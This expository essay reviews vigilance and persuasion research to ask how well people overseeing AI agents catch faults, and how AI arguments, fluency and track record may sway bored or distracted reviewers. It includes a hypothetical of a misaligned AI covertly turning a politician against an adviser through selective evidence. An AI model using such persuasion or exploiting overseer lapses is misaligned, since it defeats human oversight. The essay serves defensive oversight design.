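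Researchers who have used this method have moved away from loss of sensitivity as the main explanation. McCarley and Yamani, in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), tested 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate* (2023), a reanalysis of a different task with 553 people, emphasized the two changes named in its title. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far, reported in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026). They showed 356 people pairs of small marks in visual noise, 40 times a minute, and asked them to report when the gap between the marks was too wide. They chose the speed and the noise to make a loss of sensitivity as likely as possible.

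Over time, people adopted a stricter criterion, lapsed more often, and became less likely to guess "yes" during a lapse. The evidence against a loss of sensitivity was decisive by the usual statistical standards. McCarley and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier data set that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, and concluded that the apparent loss came from using the wrong statistical model.

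A simpler experiment gives similar evidence. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) had people judge every image in a stream as short or long, so that a missing answer could be distinguished from a "no". Participants' criterion became stricter, their sensitivity didn't change, and the growing number of missing answers did not explain the shift.

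Not every recent result agrees. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that measured sensitivity fell substantially over 18 minutes among people who got no feedback, and less among people who did. The study calculated sensitivity from hits and false alarms, so lapses could account for some of the fall.

It seems likely that people who miss a signal late in a watch could still have recognised it. So overseers can probably still tell good work from bad after half an hour of boredom, but they judge fewer items and want more evidence before they speak up.

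### Why attention gives out

Psychologists agree much less about the cause. The oldest leading explanation is that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) discuss it alongside several rivals in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*. One is that the resources stay the same but people gradually lose control over where they go, so attention drifts to unrelated thoughts. Another is opportunity cost, where thinking about something else becomes more attractive the longer a dull task lasts. A third is mindlessness, where routine makes the usual response automatic and the rare event then has to interrupt it.

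Most of these accounts include mind wandering, either as a cause of missed signals or as a symptom of something else. Gartenberg and colleagues add a finer-grained version, in which thought breaks off for tens of milliseconds at a time. They took away 57 students' phones, tracked their eyes for 40 minutes, and found growing delays between looking at one part of a display and looking at the next. An overseer's thought may be breaking off in the same way even while their eyes are on the screen.

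Recent findings count against the depletion theory. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, summarise experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance, which is hard to explain if people have simply run out of mental resources. McCarley and colleagues also count their results against the theory. Lupiáñez and colleagues don't expect a single theory to explain the decline, though, and several causes probably operate at once.

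The cause of disengagement matters for persuasion. A depleted overseer would have little attention left for the AI's work or its arguments. But if attention goes wherever the reward is greatest, a well-written explanation may hold the attention of an overseer who no longer wants to read lists of changed files. That person would be disengaged from the work but still listening to the AI, which is the reverse of what the protective view requires. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows fairly directly from the opportunity cost account.

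### Rare faults

People also miss signals because signals are rare, even at the start of a watch. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun in which participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and searched for one slightly larger than the rest. A larger disk appeared in 2% to 36% of rows, depending on the condition. When larger disks were more common, participants found a greater proportion of them and also raised more false alarms, which suggests that rarity had made participants more reluctant to report one.

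That reluctance can be perfectly sensible. Suppose an overseer treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad and wants to make as few errors as possible. The overseer should then object only to items that are more likely to be faulty than sound. If a share p of the items is faulty, the best criterion lies ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′ above the midpoint. With a sensitivity of 2, this gives:

| Share of items that are faulty | Faults caught | Sound items stopped | Errors per 100 items |
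|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 16 |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 7 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.95 |

In the last row, the overseer misses nine faults in ten and still has an excellent record. Someone who approved everything without looking would make 1 error per 100 items, so the careful overseer does barely better by this measure. The same arithmetic applies to people who screen email for phishing.

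People seem to adjust toward this equation's answer without solving it. Klein and Feltmate discuss an analysis of 30 published studies, which suggests that observers at first report more signals than there are, then cut back until their reports roughly match the true rate. If this is right, much of the vigilance decrement is learning. An overseer who approves 50 sound requests in a row and then objects less readily to the fifty-first has drawn a reasonable conclusion about the agent.

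This is a bad conclusion if misses are much worse than false alarms. When one item in a hundred is faulty and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is back at the midpoint, where the overseer catches 84% of faults. Losing a production database is surely more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary question, but the overseer's daily experience consists almost entirely of unnecessary questions.

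Overseers catch a smaller share of faults as AI becomes more reliable. If an agent improves from ten faults per hundred actions to one, the error-minimising overseer in the table goes from catching 46% of them to catching 10%. The number of faults that get through falls from 5.4 to 0.9 per hundred actions. This is still a large improvement, but it is only sixfold, while the agent's own fault rate has fallen tenfold.

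### What happens to the AI's argument

A lapse blocks out the argument along with the fault, but an overseer with a stricter criterion hears the argument in full and has become slower to object. Suppose that a persuasive case makes a faulty action look half a standard deviation less suspicious. The overseers from the first table, with a sensitivity of 2, would then do as follows, if anything they don't object to goes through:

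| Overseer | Catches ordinary faults | Catches argued faults |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attentive | 84% | 69% |
| Criterion higher by 1 | 50% | 31% |
| Lapses on 20% of items | 67% | 55% |

The stricter criterion gives no protection. The argument lowers that overseer's detection by 19 percentage points, compared with 15 for the attentive one. Lapses reduce the argument's effect to 12 points, but only because the overseer never sees some of the faults it defends. The fully attentive overseer is the most exposed to the argument, having heard all of it, but still stops more of the faults the argument defends than either of the others.

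The size of the argument's effect is invented, and a stronger argument would narrow the gaps. The default for items the overseer hasn't examined matters more. If the system held them all, it would stop the faults among them too, along with a fifth of the sound work.

When overseers' attention lapses, they may also be more likely to miss a fault than an argument. Mackworth's participants did much better once the telephone rang. An agent's request for approval can come with a sound or a flashing window, which could end a lapse just as the overseer is about to read the agent's reasons. A fault in the middle of a long file comes with no such alert. Inattentive overseers might therefore miss most of these faults and still read many of the arguments, which would be the worst combination for them.

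### From clock hands to coding agents

All of this evidence comes from people watching simple displays. Reviewing an agent's work differs in ways that could make faults either easier or harder to miss. One difference is pace. Mackworth's pointer moved every second, and McCarley's displays changed every second and a half. Even a developer who has to approve something every 10 seconds is working much more slowly than that, and can presumably stop to think, while people in the laboratory can't pause the display.

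Displays that stay still may be easier to watch as well. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that detection of stationary signals fell only a little, with almost all of the drop in about the first 35 minutes. Detection of moving signals fell more, perhaps because they tire the eyes. Teichner thought the data were poor, and complained that most researchers had never checked how well people could detect the signals before the watch began. But text and code don't move, so his results suggest the clock test may exaggerate the effect of time on a reviewer.

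More complicated tasks have produced contradictory results. The National Academies describe experiments with 6 to 36 sources of information in which performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, the decline began with the first signal. In a two-hour simulation of air traffic monitoring for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, people took longer and longer to detect changes in the letters and numbers on a screen. Being slow can be as bad for an overseer as missing the fault if the agent carries on while the overseer works out what is wrong.

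The task most like an overseer's job is in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley. They told participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, representing activity on four servers. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, with wide random variation around both. One display in five showed malicious activity, and the watch lasted 12 minutes.

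Among the 180 people in the analysis, detection fell by only about one percentage point between the first four minutes and the last four, which could easily be chance. Lapses rose from 5% of displays to 7%, but people also got slightly better at judging the numbers, which partly offset this. By the model's estimate, participants in a lapse still guessed "malicious" 70% of the time at first and 56% later, so the assumption in the tables above that an inattentive overseer always lets things pass isn't safe.

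This counts against the claim that boredom makes overseers miss a great deal. When the task involves judging meaning, a short watch may do very little harm. But 12 minutes is far shorter than the months that people spend with a coding agent, and no clock test measures the slow loss of care that some practitioners reported to Salerno and colleagues.

Laboratory observers also know exactly what they are looking for, because every double jump looks the same. The next fault in an agent's code, however, may be of a kind the overseer has never seen. Many developers struggle to spot problems in plausible-looking code, so their sensitivity is probably low even before they get bored.

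Skimming is the biggest omission. A pair of marks or a moving pointer can't be skimmed, which may partly explain why the best experiments find no loss of sensitivity. In the cybersecurity task, someone who averages all four numbers can reach a sensitivity of 2, but someone who looks at only one can't exceed 1. With the criterion midway in each case, the first person catches 84% of the malicious displays with 16% false alarms, and the second catches 69% with 31% false alarms. This loss can occur even if the second person is wide awake and looking at the first display of the day. Someone who skims an agent's work also often starts with the agent's own summary of what it has done, rather than with a part chosen at random.

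## The view that disengagement makes people easier to sway

An overseer who half-listens to an AI may take in its conclusion without thinking of any objections. Psychologists call silently thinking of objections counterarguing, and it may well take more effort than following the message. Suppose that drifting attention cuts an overseer's chance of following a bad argument from 0.9 to 0.7, but cuts the chance of spotting its flaw from 0.8 to 0.3. In McGuire's two-step model, the chance of persuasion then rises from 0.18 to 0.49. Since the 1960s, psychologists have been testing whether distraction makes people easier to persuade by reducing counterarguing.

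### Distraction and counterarguing

In 1964 Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby described experiments in which college fraternity members heard a speech attacking fraternities. Some watched a film of the speaker, while others heard the same speech over an amusing, unrelated film. Those who watched the unrelated film tended to be more persuaded. Festinger and Maccoby thought that people normally argue in their heads with a speech they dislike, and that the unrelated film kept these listeners too busy to do so.

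Another possibility was that people value a message more when they have had to work to hear it. Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock saw a way to separate the two explanations. If effort is the explanation, distraction should make any message more persuasive. If distraction works by disrupting thought, it should make a weak message more persuasive, because people think of fewer objections, and a strong message less persuasive, because they think of fewer reasons to agree.

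In the first of two experiments, published in 1976, 132 students heard either a strong or a weak case for higher tuition. Meanwhile, they had to record flashes on a screen, which came at one of four rates, including none at all. Their average acceptance of the proposal was as follows:

| Distraction | Weak case | Strong case | Strong minus weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.84 | 0.66 | 1.50 |
| Low | −0.46 | 0.95 | 1.41 |
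| Medium | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| High | 0.23 | −0.11 | −0.34 |

From no distraction to high distraction, the weak case gained 1.07 points and the strong case lost 0.77. The average of the two hardly changed, from −0.09 to 0.06, so distraction didn't make the students more gullible in general. But by the medium rate they had stopped responding to the difference between the strong case and the weak one. The apparent preference for the weak case in the last row could easily be chance, since there were only about 16 students in each condition.

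The second experiment used messages for a position that the students were already inclined to accept. Again, distraction made the message that provoked objections more persuasive and the one that provoked agreement less persuasive. This matters for overseers because they usually want to say yes. Poor reasons can put off an attentive person even when they would like to believe the conclusion, and distraction makes that less likely.

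The distracting task was a monitoring task. The students watched a display and recorded flashes while someone made a case to them, much as an engineer might watch a dashboard while a coding agent explains its plan. But the students were busy, whereas a bored overseer has attention to spare. The overseer could use it to think of objections, but may daydream instead. Daydreaming probably interferes with thinking of objections much as recording the flashes did, but the experiment can't confirm this.

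A rival reading of the table favours the protective view. If the flashes stopped students from hearing the message, the strong and weak cases would still have converged, because students would not have heard the arguments in either. To tell which reading is right, researchers need to know what distracted people took in.

Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, measured this. They gave 83 students a newsletter with strong or weak arguments for making undergraduates sit comprehensive exams. All the students read it while a tape played coffee shop sounds, and for about half, the tape included a loud conversation between a man and a woman getting to know each other. Beforehand, the students had written a letter about something that made them very happy or very angry, and had drunk Coke or bitter tonic water to reinforce the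 mood.

| Effect measured | Little distraction | Heavy distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rather than weak arguments, on how likely the promised outcomes seemed (0 to 10) | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Strong rather than weak arguments, on attitude to voting for the exams (−5 to +5) | 2.61 | 0.62 |
| Good rather than bad mood, on the same attitude | −0.73 | 1.79 |

The distracted students had understood the arguments, since they found the outcomes promised by strong arguments more believable than those promised by weak ones, by the same margin as the other students. But they made little use of these judgments when forming an overall opinion and relied on their mood instead. A distracted overseer could notice that an agent's reasons are weak and still feel that the plan is fine.

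The students also voted in a straw poll, which is closer to an overseer's decision than an attitude scale is. Strong arguments raised the share voting for the exams by 51 percentage points among the less distracted students and by 38 points among the more distracted, a difference that could be due to chance. Distraction may therefore damage people's opinions more than their decisions.

More time to think also seems to help. When students in a later experiment by Albarracin and Wyer had extra time, distraction no longer changed how much the arguments mattered. Strong arguments improved attitudes by 1.10 points with distraction and 1.05 without it. This is encouraging for the idea of making overseers pause before they approve something, although the arguments didn't move even the undistracted students very much.

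### What moves people who are not thinking

Petty later developed a general theory with John Cacioppo. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), they use "elaboration" to mean careful thought about the arguments that bear on an issue. It ranges from none to working through every argument and fitting it into what one already believes. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when the issue affects them or they feel responsible, and distraction or lack of knowledge can reduce ability. The flashes on the screen reduced ability, while boredom and indifference mainly reduce motivation.

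In Petty and Cacioppo's model, people who think hard about a message follow the central route, and the quality of the arguments determines how much their opinions change. People who don't think hard follow the peripheral route, forming an opinion without examining the arguments. They rely on cues such as an expert or attractive source, a large number of arguments, or a good or bad mood. The model therefore predicts that inattentive people respond less to a message's content and more to these cues.

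A well-known test of this, published in 1983, used an invented brand of disposable razor. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed 160 students a booklet of 12 advertisements. Half the students expected to choose a razor as a gift and read that the new brand would soon be on sale in their city. The other half expected to choose a toothpaste and read that the razor was being sold only on the East Coast. The razor's advertisement made either strong claims, such as twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor, or weak ones, such as that it came in various colours. It showed either two sports stars or two ordinary people from Bakersfield, California. The students then rated the razor from −4 to +4:

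| Advertisement | Choosing a toothpaste | Choosing a razor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak claims, ordinary people | −0.12 | −1.10 |
| Weak claims, sports stars | 1.21 | −1.36 |
| Strong claims, ordinary people | 0.96 | 1.98 |
| Strong claims, sports stars | 1.85 | 1.80 |

Celebrities raised ratings by about a point among students who had no razor to choose. These students liked a razor advertised with weak claims and celebrities slightly more than one advertised with strong claims and unknown people. Celebrities made no difference to students who were about to pick a razor, but the quality of the claims shifted their ratings by more than three points, compared with less than one point for the other group.

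However, the stars did not affect how likely students said they were to buy the razor, even among those who liked it more because of them. The claims did affect this. As with the straw vote, people seem to be a little more sensible about what they will do than about what they like, although students who say on a questionnaire that they would buy a razor may not buy it. An overseer might likewise find an agent impressive without approving everything it proposes.

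According to the theory, opinions formed from cues also fade faster and give way more easily to counterarguments. This is a drawback for a politician or a soap company, but not for an agent seeking permission to delete something, because the overseer's favourable impression only has to last until they approve the request.

### Involvement across many experiments

*Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) pooled 38 studies that compared people who were involved in an issue with people who weren't. The effect of involvement depended on why people cared about the issue. In 20 of the studies, the issue affected something the participants wanted, such as an easier degree or a better razor. In these studies, strong arguments persuaded involved people more than uninvolved people, by 0.31 standard deviations, and weak arguments persuaded them less, by 0.26. Petty and Cacioppo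 had predicted this pattern.

The trouble is that it came mostly from one circle of researchers. Johnson and Eagly separated the studies by Petty, Cacioppo and others with ties to Ohio State University from everybody else's:

| Researchers | Extra persuasion of involved people by strong arguments | Extra persuasion of involved people by weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio State circle | 0.56 | −0.58 |
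| Others | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Neither figure in the bottom row is clearly different from zero. Students who rated the arguments for the meta-analysis didn't find the Ohio State ones more sharply divided into strong and weak than the others. The Ohio State researchers may have been better at making people feel involved, though 40% of the studies included no check of this, or they may have been less inclined to publish disappointing results. The 1976 experiment on distraction also came from Ohio State.

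The studies were also narrow in topic, with 16 of the 20 about college policies and 11 of those about comprehensive exams. Johnson and Eagly add that they weren't setting out to test the elaboration likelihood model and would have chosen different comparisons if they had been. Still, the result is a problem for the claim that disengaged overseers are easy to sway. That claim depends on uninvolved people accepting weak arguments that involved people reject, and researchers outside one circle found no sign of this.

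Other kinds of involvement made people harder to persuade. When an issue touched people's lasting values, those who were more involved were harder to persuade by 0.48 standard deviations, and strong arguments didn't reverse this. People who expected others to judge their opinion were also slightly harder to persuade, by 0.17 standard deviations, though only five studies tested this. If these results carry over to overseeing AI, an engineer who treats the safety of production data as a matter of principle, or expects to justify each approval to a colleague, should be harder to persuade than one who only wants the job to go well.

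Larger, more recent studies have tested a related prediction, that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition. In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris at many universities. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that the 2,365 participants found strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, but that those who enjoyed thinking didn't reliably show a larger difference.

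Petty and Cacioppo objected to how the replication was done, and in 2017 Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu found the predicted pattern with a revised procedure. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports a later test of the revised procedure in nine places, with 1,219 participants. The pattern appeared again, but it was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had found and accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's responses.

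Like intelligence, a taste for thinking is a lasting trait, so these replications are only indirect evidence about disengagement. A 2015 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter covered 134 effects and broadly supported the model's main prediction, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*. Inattention probably makes people less sensitive to the quality of an argument, but by less than the early experiments implied.

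### Strong arguments are not always true

In these experiments, a message is strong if it produces mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it produces mostly unfavourable ones. Johnson and Eagly note that Petty and Cacioppo define the terms this way. A false argument therefore counts as strong if careful readers would find it convincing.

Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, raised a related problem. Their experiment suggested that "argument quality" in these studies mixes up the strength of an argument with its valence, meaning how good or bad the thing it promises is. The razor advertisement seems to be an example. People would readily believe that a razor comes in several colours, but few would buy one for that reason. Attentive students who rejected the weak advertisement had noticed that it offered nothing they wanted. An overseer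 has to detect lies and mistakes in reasoning, which these students hadn't done.

In the experiments, distraction made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive. It should therefore give overseers some protection against an AI that makes a false but convincing case, while leaving them more exposed to one that makes a poor case. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders, the people being persuaded seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. For most people, then, a capable AI's bad arguments are probably already convincing enough to count as strong, and more of them will be as AI improves.

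But the same argument can seem strong to one overseer and weak to another. A manager may find an agent's explanation of a database change convincing, while a database engineer would see within a minute that it makes no sense. Distraction would make the manager a little harder to persuade and the engineer easier. So expert overseers, whom an organisation is most likely to put in charge of dangerous systems, lose the most resistance to persuasion when their attention drifts.

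### Fluency, length and a good record

AI systems also supply many cues. Their fluent writing makes them sound like experts, they can easily produce many arguments, and an agent that has worked well for months has a better track record than most human persuaders. If the elaboration likelihood model is right, all three cues should work better on someone who skims. This is an inference from persuasion experiments about exams and razors, but parts of it have some support.

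In an experiment that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1984, some students read as many as nine weak arguments, and involvement made an unusually large difference to how they responded. Johnson and Eagly suggest that the number of arguments impressed the uninvolved students, while the involved ones read all nine and became more convinced that the case was bad. An overseer who skims a long, orderly explanation of why a command is safe may respond like the uninvolved students.

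An AI usually offers arguments and cues together, and inattention weakens the effect of the arguments while strengthening the effect of the cues. The razor ratings roughly illustrate how these effects could combine. With strong claims and no celebrities, the uninvolved students rated the razor about a point lower than the involved students did, so not caring gave them some protection. With strong claims and celebrities, the two groups gave almost the same rating. With weak claims and celebrities, the uninvolved students rated the razor more than two and a half points higher than the involved students did. By this analogy, a fluent AI with a convincing case would persuade alert and bored overseers about equally, and boredom would do the most harm when the AI is impressive but its case is poor.

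Some psychologists doubt that arguments and cues work in different ways. As Albarracin and Wyer recount, Arie Kruglanski, Erik Thompson and Scott Spiegel argued in 1999 that people use both as evidence and reason from them in the same "if-then" fashion. "If an expert recommends it, it's probably right" is one such inference, and an easy one. On this account, inattentive people rely on whichever evidence is easy to use, so a one-line argument could sway a skimmer as effectively as a famous name. Grigorev's agent made an argument about that short when it remarked that deleting everything at once would be quicker.

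A good record is also a sound reason to believe someone, and attentive people use it too. *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* compares the theory with one in which a rational person combines the quality of an argument with the reliability of its source. Participants judged how strongly a fictitious character would believe a claim. Both quality and reliability affected their judgments, and the influence of each didn't depend on whether the character was thinking hard. The participants weren't distracted themselves, so this shows how people expect persuasion to work more than how it does. But if the rational account is right, an AI's reputation will still influence an overseer who is paying attention.

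Stiff's *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* offers another alternative, based on Daniel Kahneman's idea that mental capacity expands when a task demands more. People who make more effort could then take in both the arguments and the cues without neglecting either.

These disputes expose a weakness in the elaboration likelihood model. The same feature can count as a cue in one study and an argument in another. Before the razor experiment, Petty and Cacioppo ran a similar one with shampoo, in which attractive endorsers swayed involved and uninvolved students equally. Petty and colleagues explained afterwards that the endorsers' beautiful hair might have been evidence that the shampoo worked. That is plausible, but a theory is hard to disprove if researchers can reclassify a cue after seeing the results, a criticism that Simply Psychology also reports. Similarly, an agent's clear,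 confident explanation might be a superficial cue, or it might be decent evidence that the agent understands the task.

### The adviser nobody checks

All these experiments test how well people judge a single message. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Rushing is more worried about people who never start judging. He imagines a busy politician whose AI is trying to turn them against a longtime human adviser. The AI has usually been right. Once, when the politician ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI reports that the adviser is disloyal.

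Over the next month, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank criticises the adviser's record, and voters send angry emails. The same AI is behind all of this, directly or indirectly. When the politician asks it for the evidence on the other side, it picks the weakest points. The accusation is surprising, but so were many of the AI's earlier claims that turned out to be true, and nothing about this one looks different.

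The general argument is that people come to trust an adviser because it is useful. The more often it is right, the less sense it makes to spend time checking its advice, and people who check everything fall behind those who don't. Rushing expects that the AI will rarely need to lie outright, because it can highlight some facts and leave out others. The AI also needs to succeed only occasionally, while the people it advises have to be on guard all the time. The vigilance experiments give little reason to think people can do that.

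Rushing assumes that the AI is trying to deceive people, that nobody has taken precautions, and that the AI is better than humans at every job that can be done remotely. Even with these pessimistic assumptions, one commenter on the post wasn't convinced. The commenter pointed out that human technical advisers already hold a similar position and are often "quite misaligned", for example because they exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases. Politicians sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little. These advisers have a good deal of influence, but nobody would call them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. With low confidence, the commenter expected AI advisers to be much the same unless events became so hard to follow that leaders had to defer to them on almost everything.

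Rushing replied that human advisers are limited in ways that an AI would not be. They have trouble influencing many decision-makers at once, and the people they advise still do most of the work of deciding whether a claim is true, and talk to people who disagree. An AI that summarises a leader's documents and conversations would take over much of that work and control what the leader sees. The commenter accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to an AI that capable, but objected to calling this persuasion, because the temptation would come from the AI's competence rather than any special skill at arguing.

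The commenter seems to be right about the word, and the distinction affects whether disengagement protects an overseer. If an AI wins by arguing, an overseer who doesn't read its arguments may be safer. But if it wins because people defer to it, its recommendation is enough to sway the overseer, and even someone who skims will see that recommendation. Skipping the explanation would then offer no protection and would remove a chance to notice that something was wrong.

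Close attention might not protect the overseer either. Rushing's politician thinks carefully about the accusation, and even remembers occasions when the AI was wrong, but nearly all the evidence has come through the AI. The politician lacks a source independent of the AI, such as a frank talk with the accused adviser. Rushing doubts that even this would be enough, because by then the adviser's word would be one argument against many.

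## The view that overseers should study the work and not the AI's arguments

The three views so far treat an overseer's attention as a single quantity. On the fourth view, an overseer can study an AI's work closely while paying little attention to its arguments for approval.

In the signal detection example above, a fully attentive overseer caught 84% of ordinary faults but only 69% of those the AI argued for, because a persuasive case made faulty actions look less suspicious. If a rule hid that case from the overseer and changed nothing else, the overseer would catch 84% of both, which is better than the result at any level of boredom. Real procedures may fall well short of this, because people still see the AI's recommendation or stop examining the work along with the arguments.

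### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step in a procedure that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used such steps first, such as checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on people receiving AI advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly three times out of four.

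In some conditions, people saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with figures on carbohydrate and flavour to explain it. In the forcing conditions, they saw the suggestion only after clicking a button, making their own choice, or waiting 30 seconds, depending on the condition. In another condition, they had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
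| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Seeing the suggestion immediately lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points on the meals that the AI got wrong, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points. The three designs did about equally well, so choosing before seeing the suggestion had no clear advantage over just waiting for it.

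Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy, apparently because people did slightly worse when the AI was right. The totals imply that they found the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. That gap could be chance, but In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes the same problem more generally, with people often overruling a correct AI because they can't tell when to follow it. On these figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile where accepting a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

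Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The methods performed worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on something closer to a coding agent's output. The researchers showed 214 people an AI's plan and finished draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained one planted error each. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another worked out what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than people who answered the what-if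 questions, but none of the three groups differed reliably from the control group.

The statistical model in the same study is also hard to interpret. The assumptions group ranks first for accuracy in the raw scores but last in the model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks. The model also reverses the ranking of the other groups and makes tasks with errors look easier than tasks without them, so Ghosh and colleagues may have coded the outcome in reverse.

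None of these AIs was trying hard to persuade anybody. According to *AI Watchdog*, there is no known test of cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulative design in longer AI conversations, the case that matters most here. Forcing seems to make people somewhat less likely to follow a bare suggestion, but that is weak evidence that it would help against a good argument, which the overseer would still read afterwards.

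### Keeping context from forensic examiners

Forensic scientists have long worried about information that sways people who judge evidence. A fingerprint examiner who hears that a suspect has confessed has a reason to expect a match, although the confession doesn't change the prints. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which examiners re-examined prints and changed 17% of their own earlier judgments when they believed that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines.

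Linear sequential unmasking is meant to prevent this by having examiners start with the evidence from the crime scene and see the suspect's material only later (Dror, 2025, *Biased and Biasing*). The FBI moved towards this order partly because it had wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the error came partly from circular reasoning, in which examiners read features of Mayfield's print into the Madrid print.

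An expanded version of the procedure also covers information that examiners do need. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, examiners using this version should first see the information that is least likely to bias them, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist should therefore examine the body before reading anyone's account of the death.

An overseer of a coding agent could work in the same order. They would read the command and the list of what it would delete, write down whether they would allow it, and only then open the agent's explanation. If they changed their mind, the note would show that the explanation had changed it. A second person could then review only those cases, which would probably be a small share of the total.

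These studies show that context changes examiners' judgments, but they don't measure how many mistakes unmasking prevents. Some forensic scientists object that context makes their decisions more accurate, since people who confess usually are guilty. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled how forensic decisions affect convictions. In his model, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise sharply if irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on less evidence.

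One reason for overseers to study the work and not the AI's arguments is to avoid double counting. A jury that hears about a confession and a fingerprint match will treat them as separate evidence, even if the confession helped to produce the match. An organisation can make the same mistake with AI. It may think it has two assurances that a change is safe, the agent's and the reviewer's, when the reviewer has only been convinced by the agent.

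The comparison with fingerprints is imperfect because an agent's explanation of its own code is usually relevant to the code, while a confession is irrelevant to the pattern on a fingerprint. This is a reason to show overseers the explanation later rather than withhold it, but delay protects them less than withholding would.

### Checkers with no stake in approval

Grigorev wanted his website finished and also had to decide whether each command was safe. Most people who supervise coding agents are in the same position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends role separation, meaning that the person who checks an AI's output should not benefit from its approval.

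The reasoning is that a reviewer who gains from saying yes will easily accept a mediocre argument for it. But Mitchell and colleagues give no measured effect, and using a separate checker could also do harm. In the persuasion studies that Johnson and Eagly pooled, people whose own interests were at stake were, if anything, better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. A separate checker has no reason to want approval, but may also have little reason to care whether the output is right. Having to justify the decision to someone might restore some of that motivation.

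More evidence exists on adding a second checker, although this adds effort as well as independence. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory version of mammogram reading in which pairs missed fewer targets than people working alone. In another experiment it describes, people missed fewer rare targets when each of them searched for a different type. For an agent's work, one reviewer might look only for deletions and another only for leaked passwords. However, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that studies disagree about whether a second reader reduces the tendency to miss targets because they are rare.

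### Breaks, feedback and planted faults

Hiding the AI's arguments doesn't help a reviewer who has stopped looking at the code. Breaks and feedback both helped people stay attentive in Mackworth's clock-watching experiment. Rotation, which moves people between tasks or between work with and without AI, might help for the same reasons breaks do, but Mitchell and colleagues don't report measuring its effect.

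Feedback can backfire when faults are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on searching for rare targets, including road hazards and abnormal blood cells. In several of these, truthful feedback after each decision made people more reluctant to report a target. Someone who hears "correct, nothing there" fifty times in a row learns that targets are rare. Feedback that exaggerated people's misses had the opposite effect, but an employer could not lie to reviewers about their performance for long.

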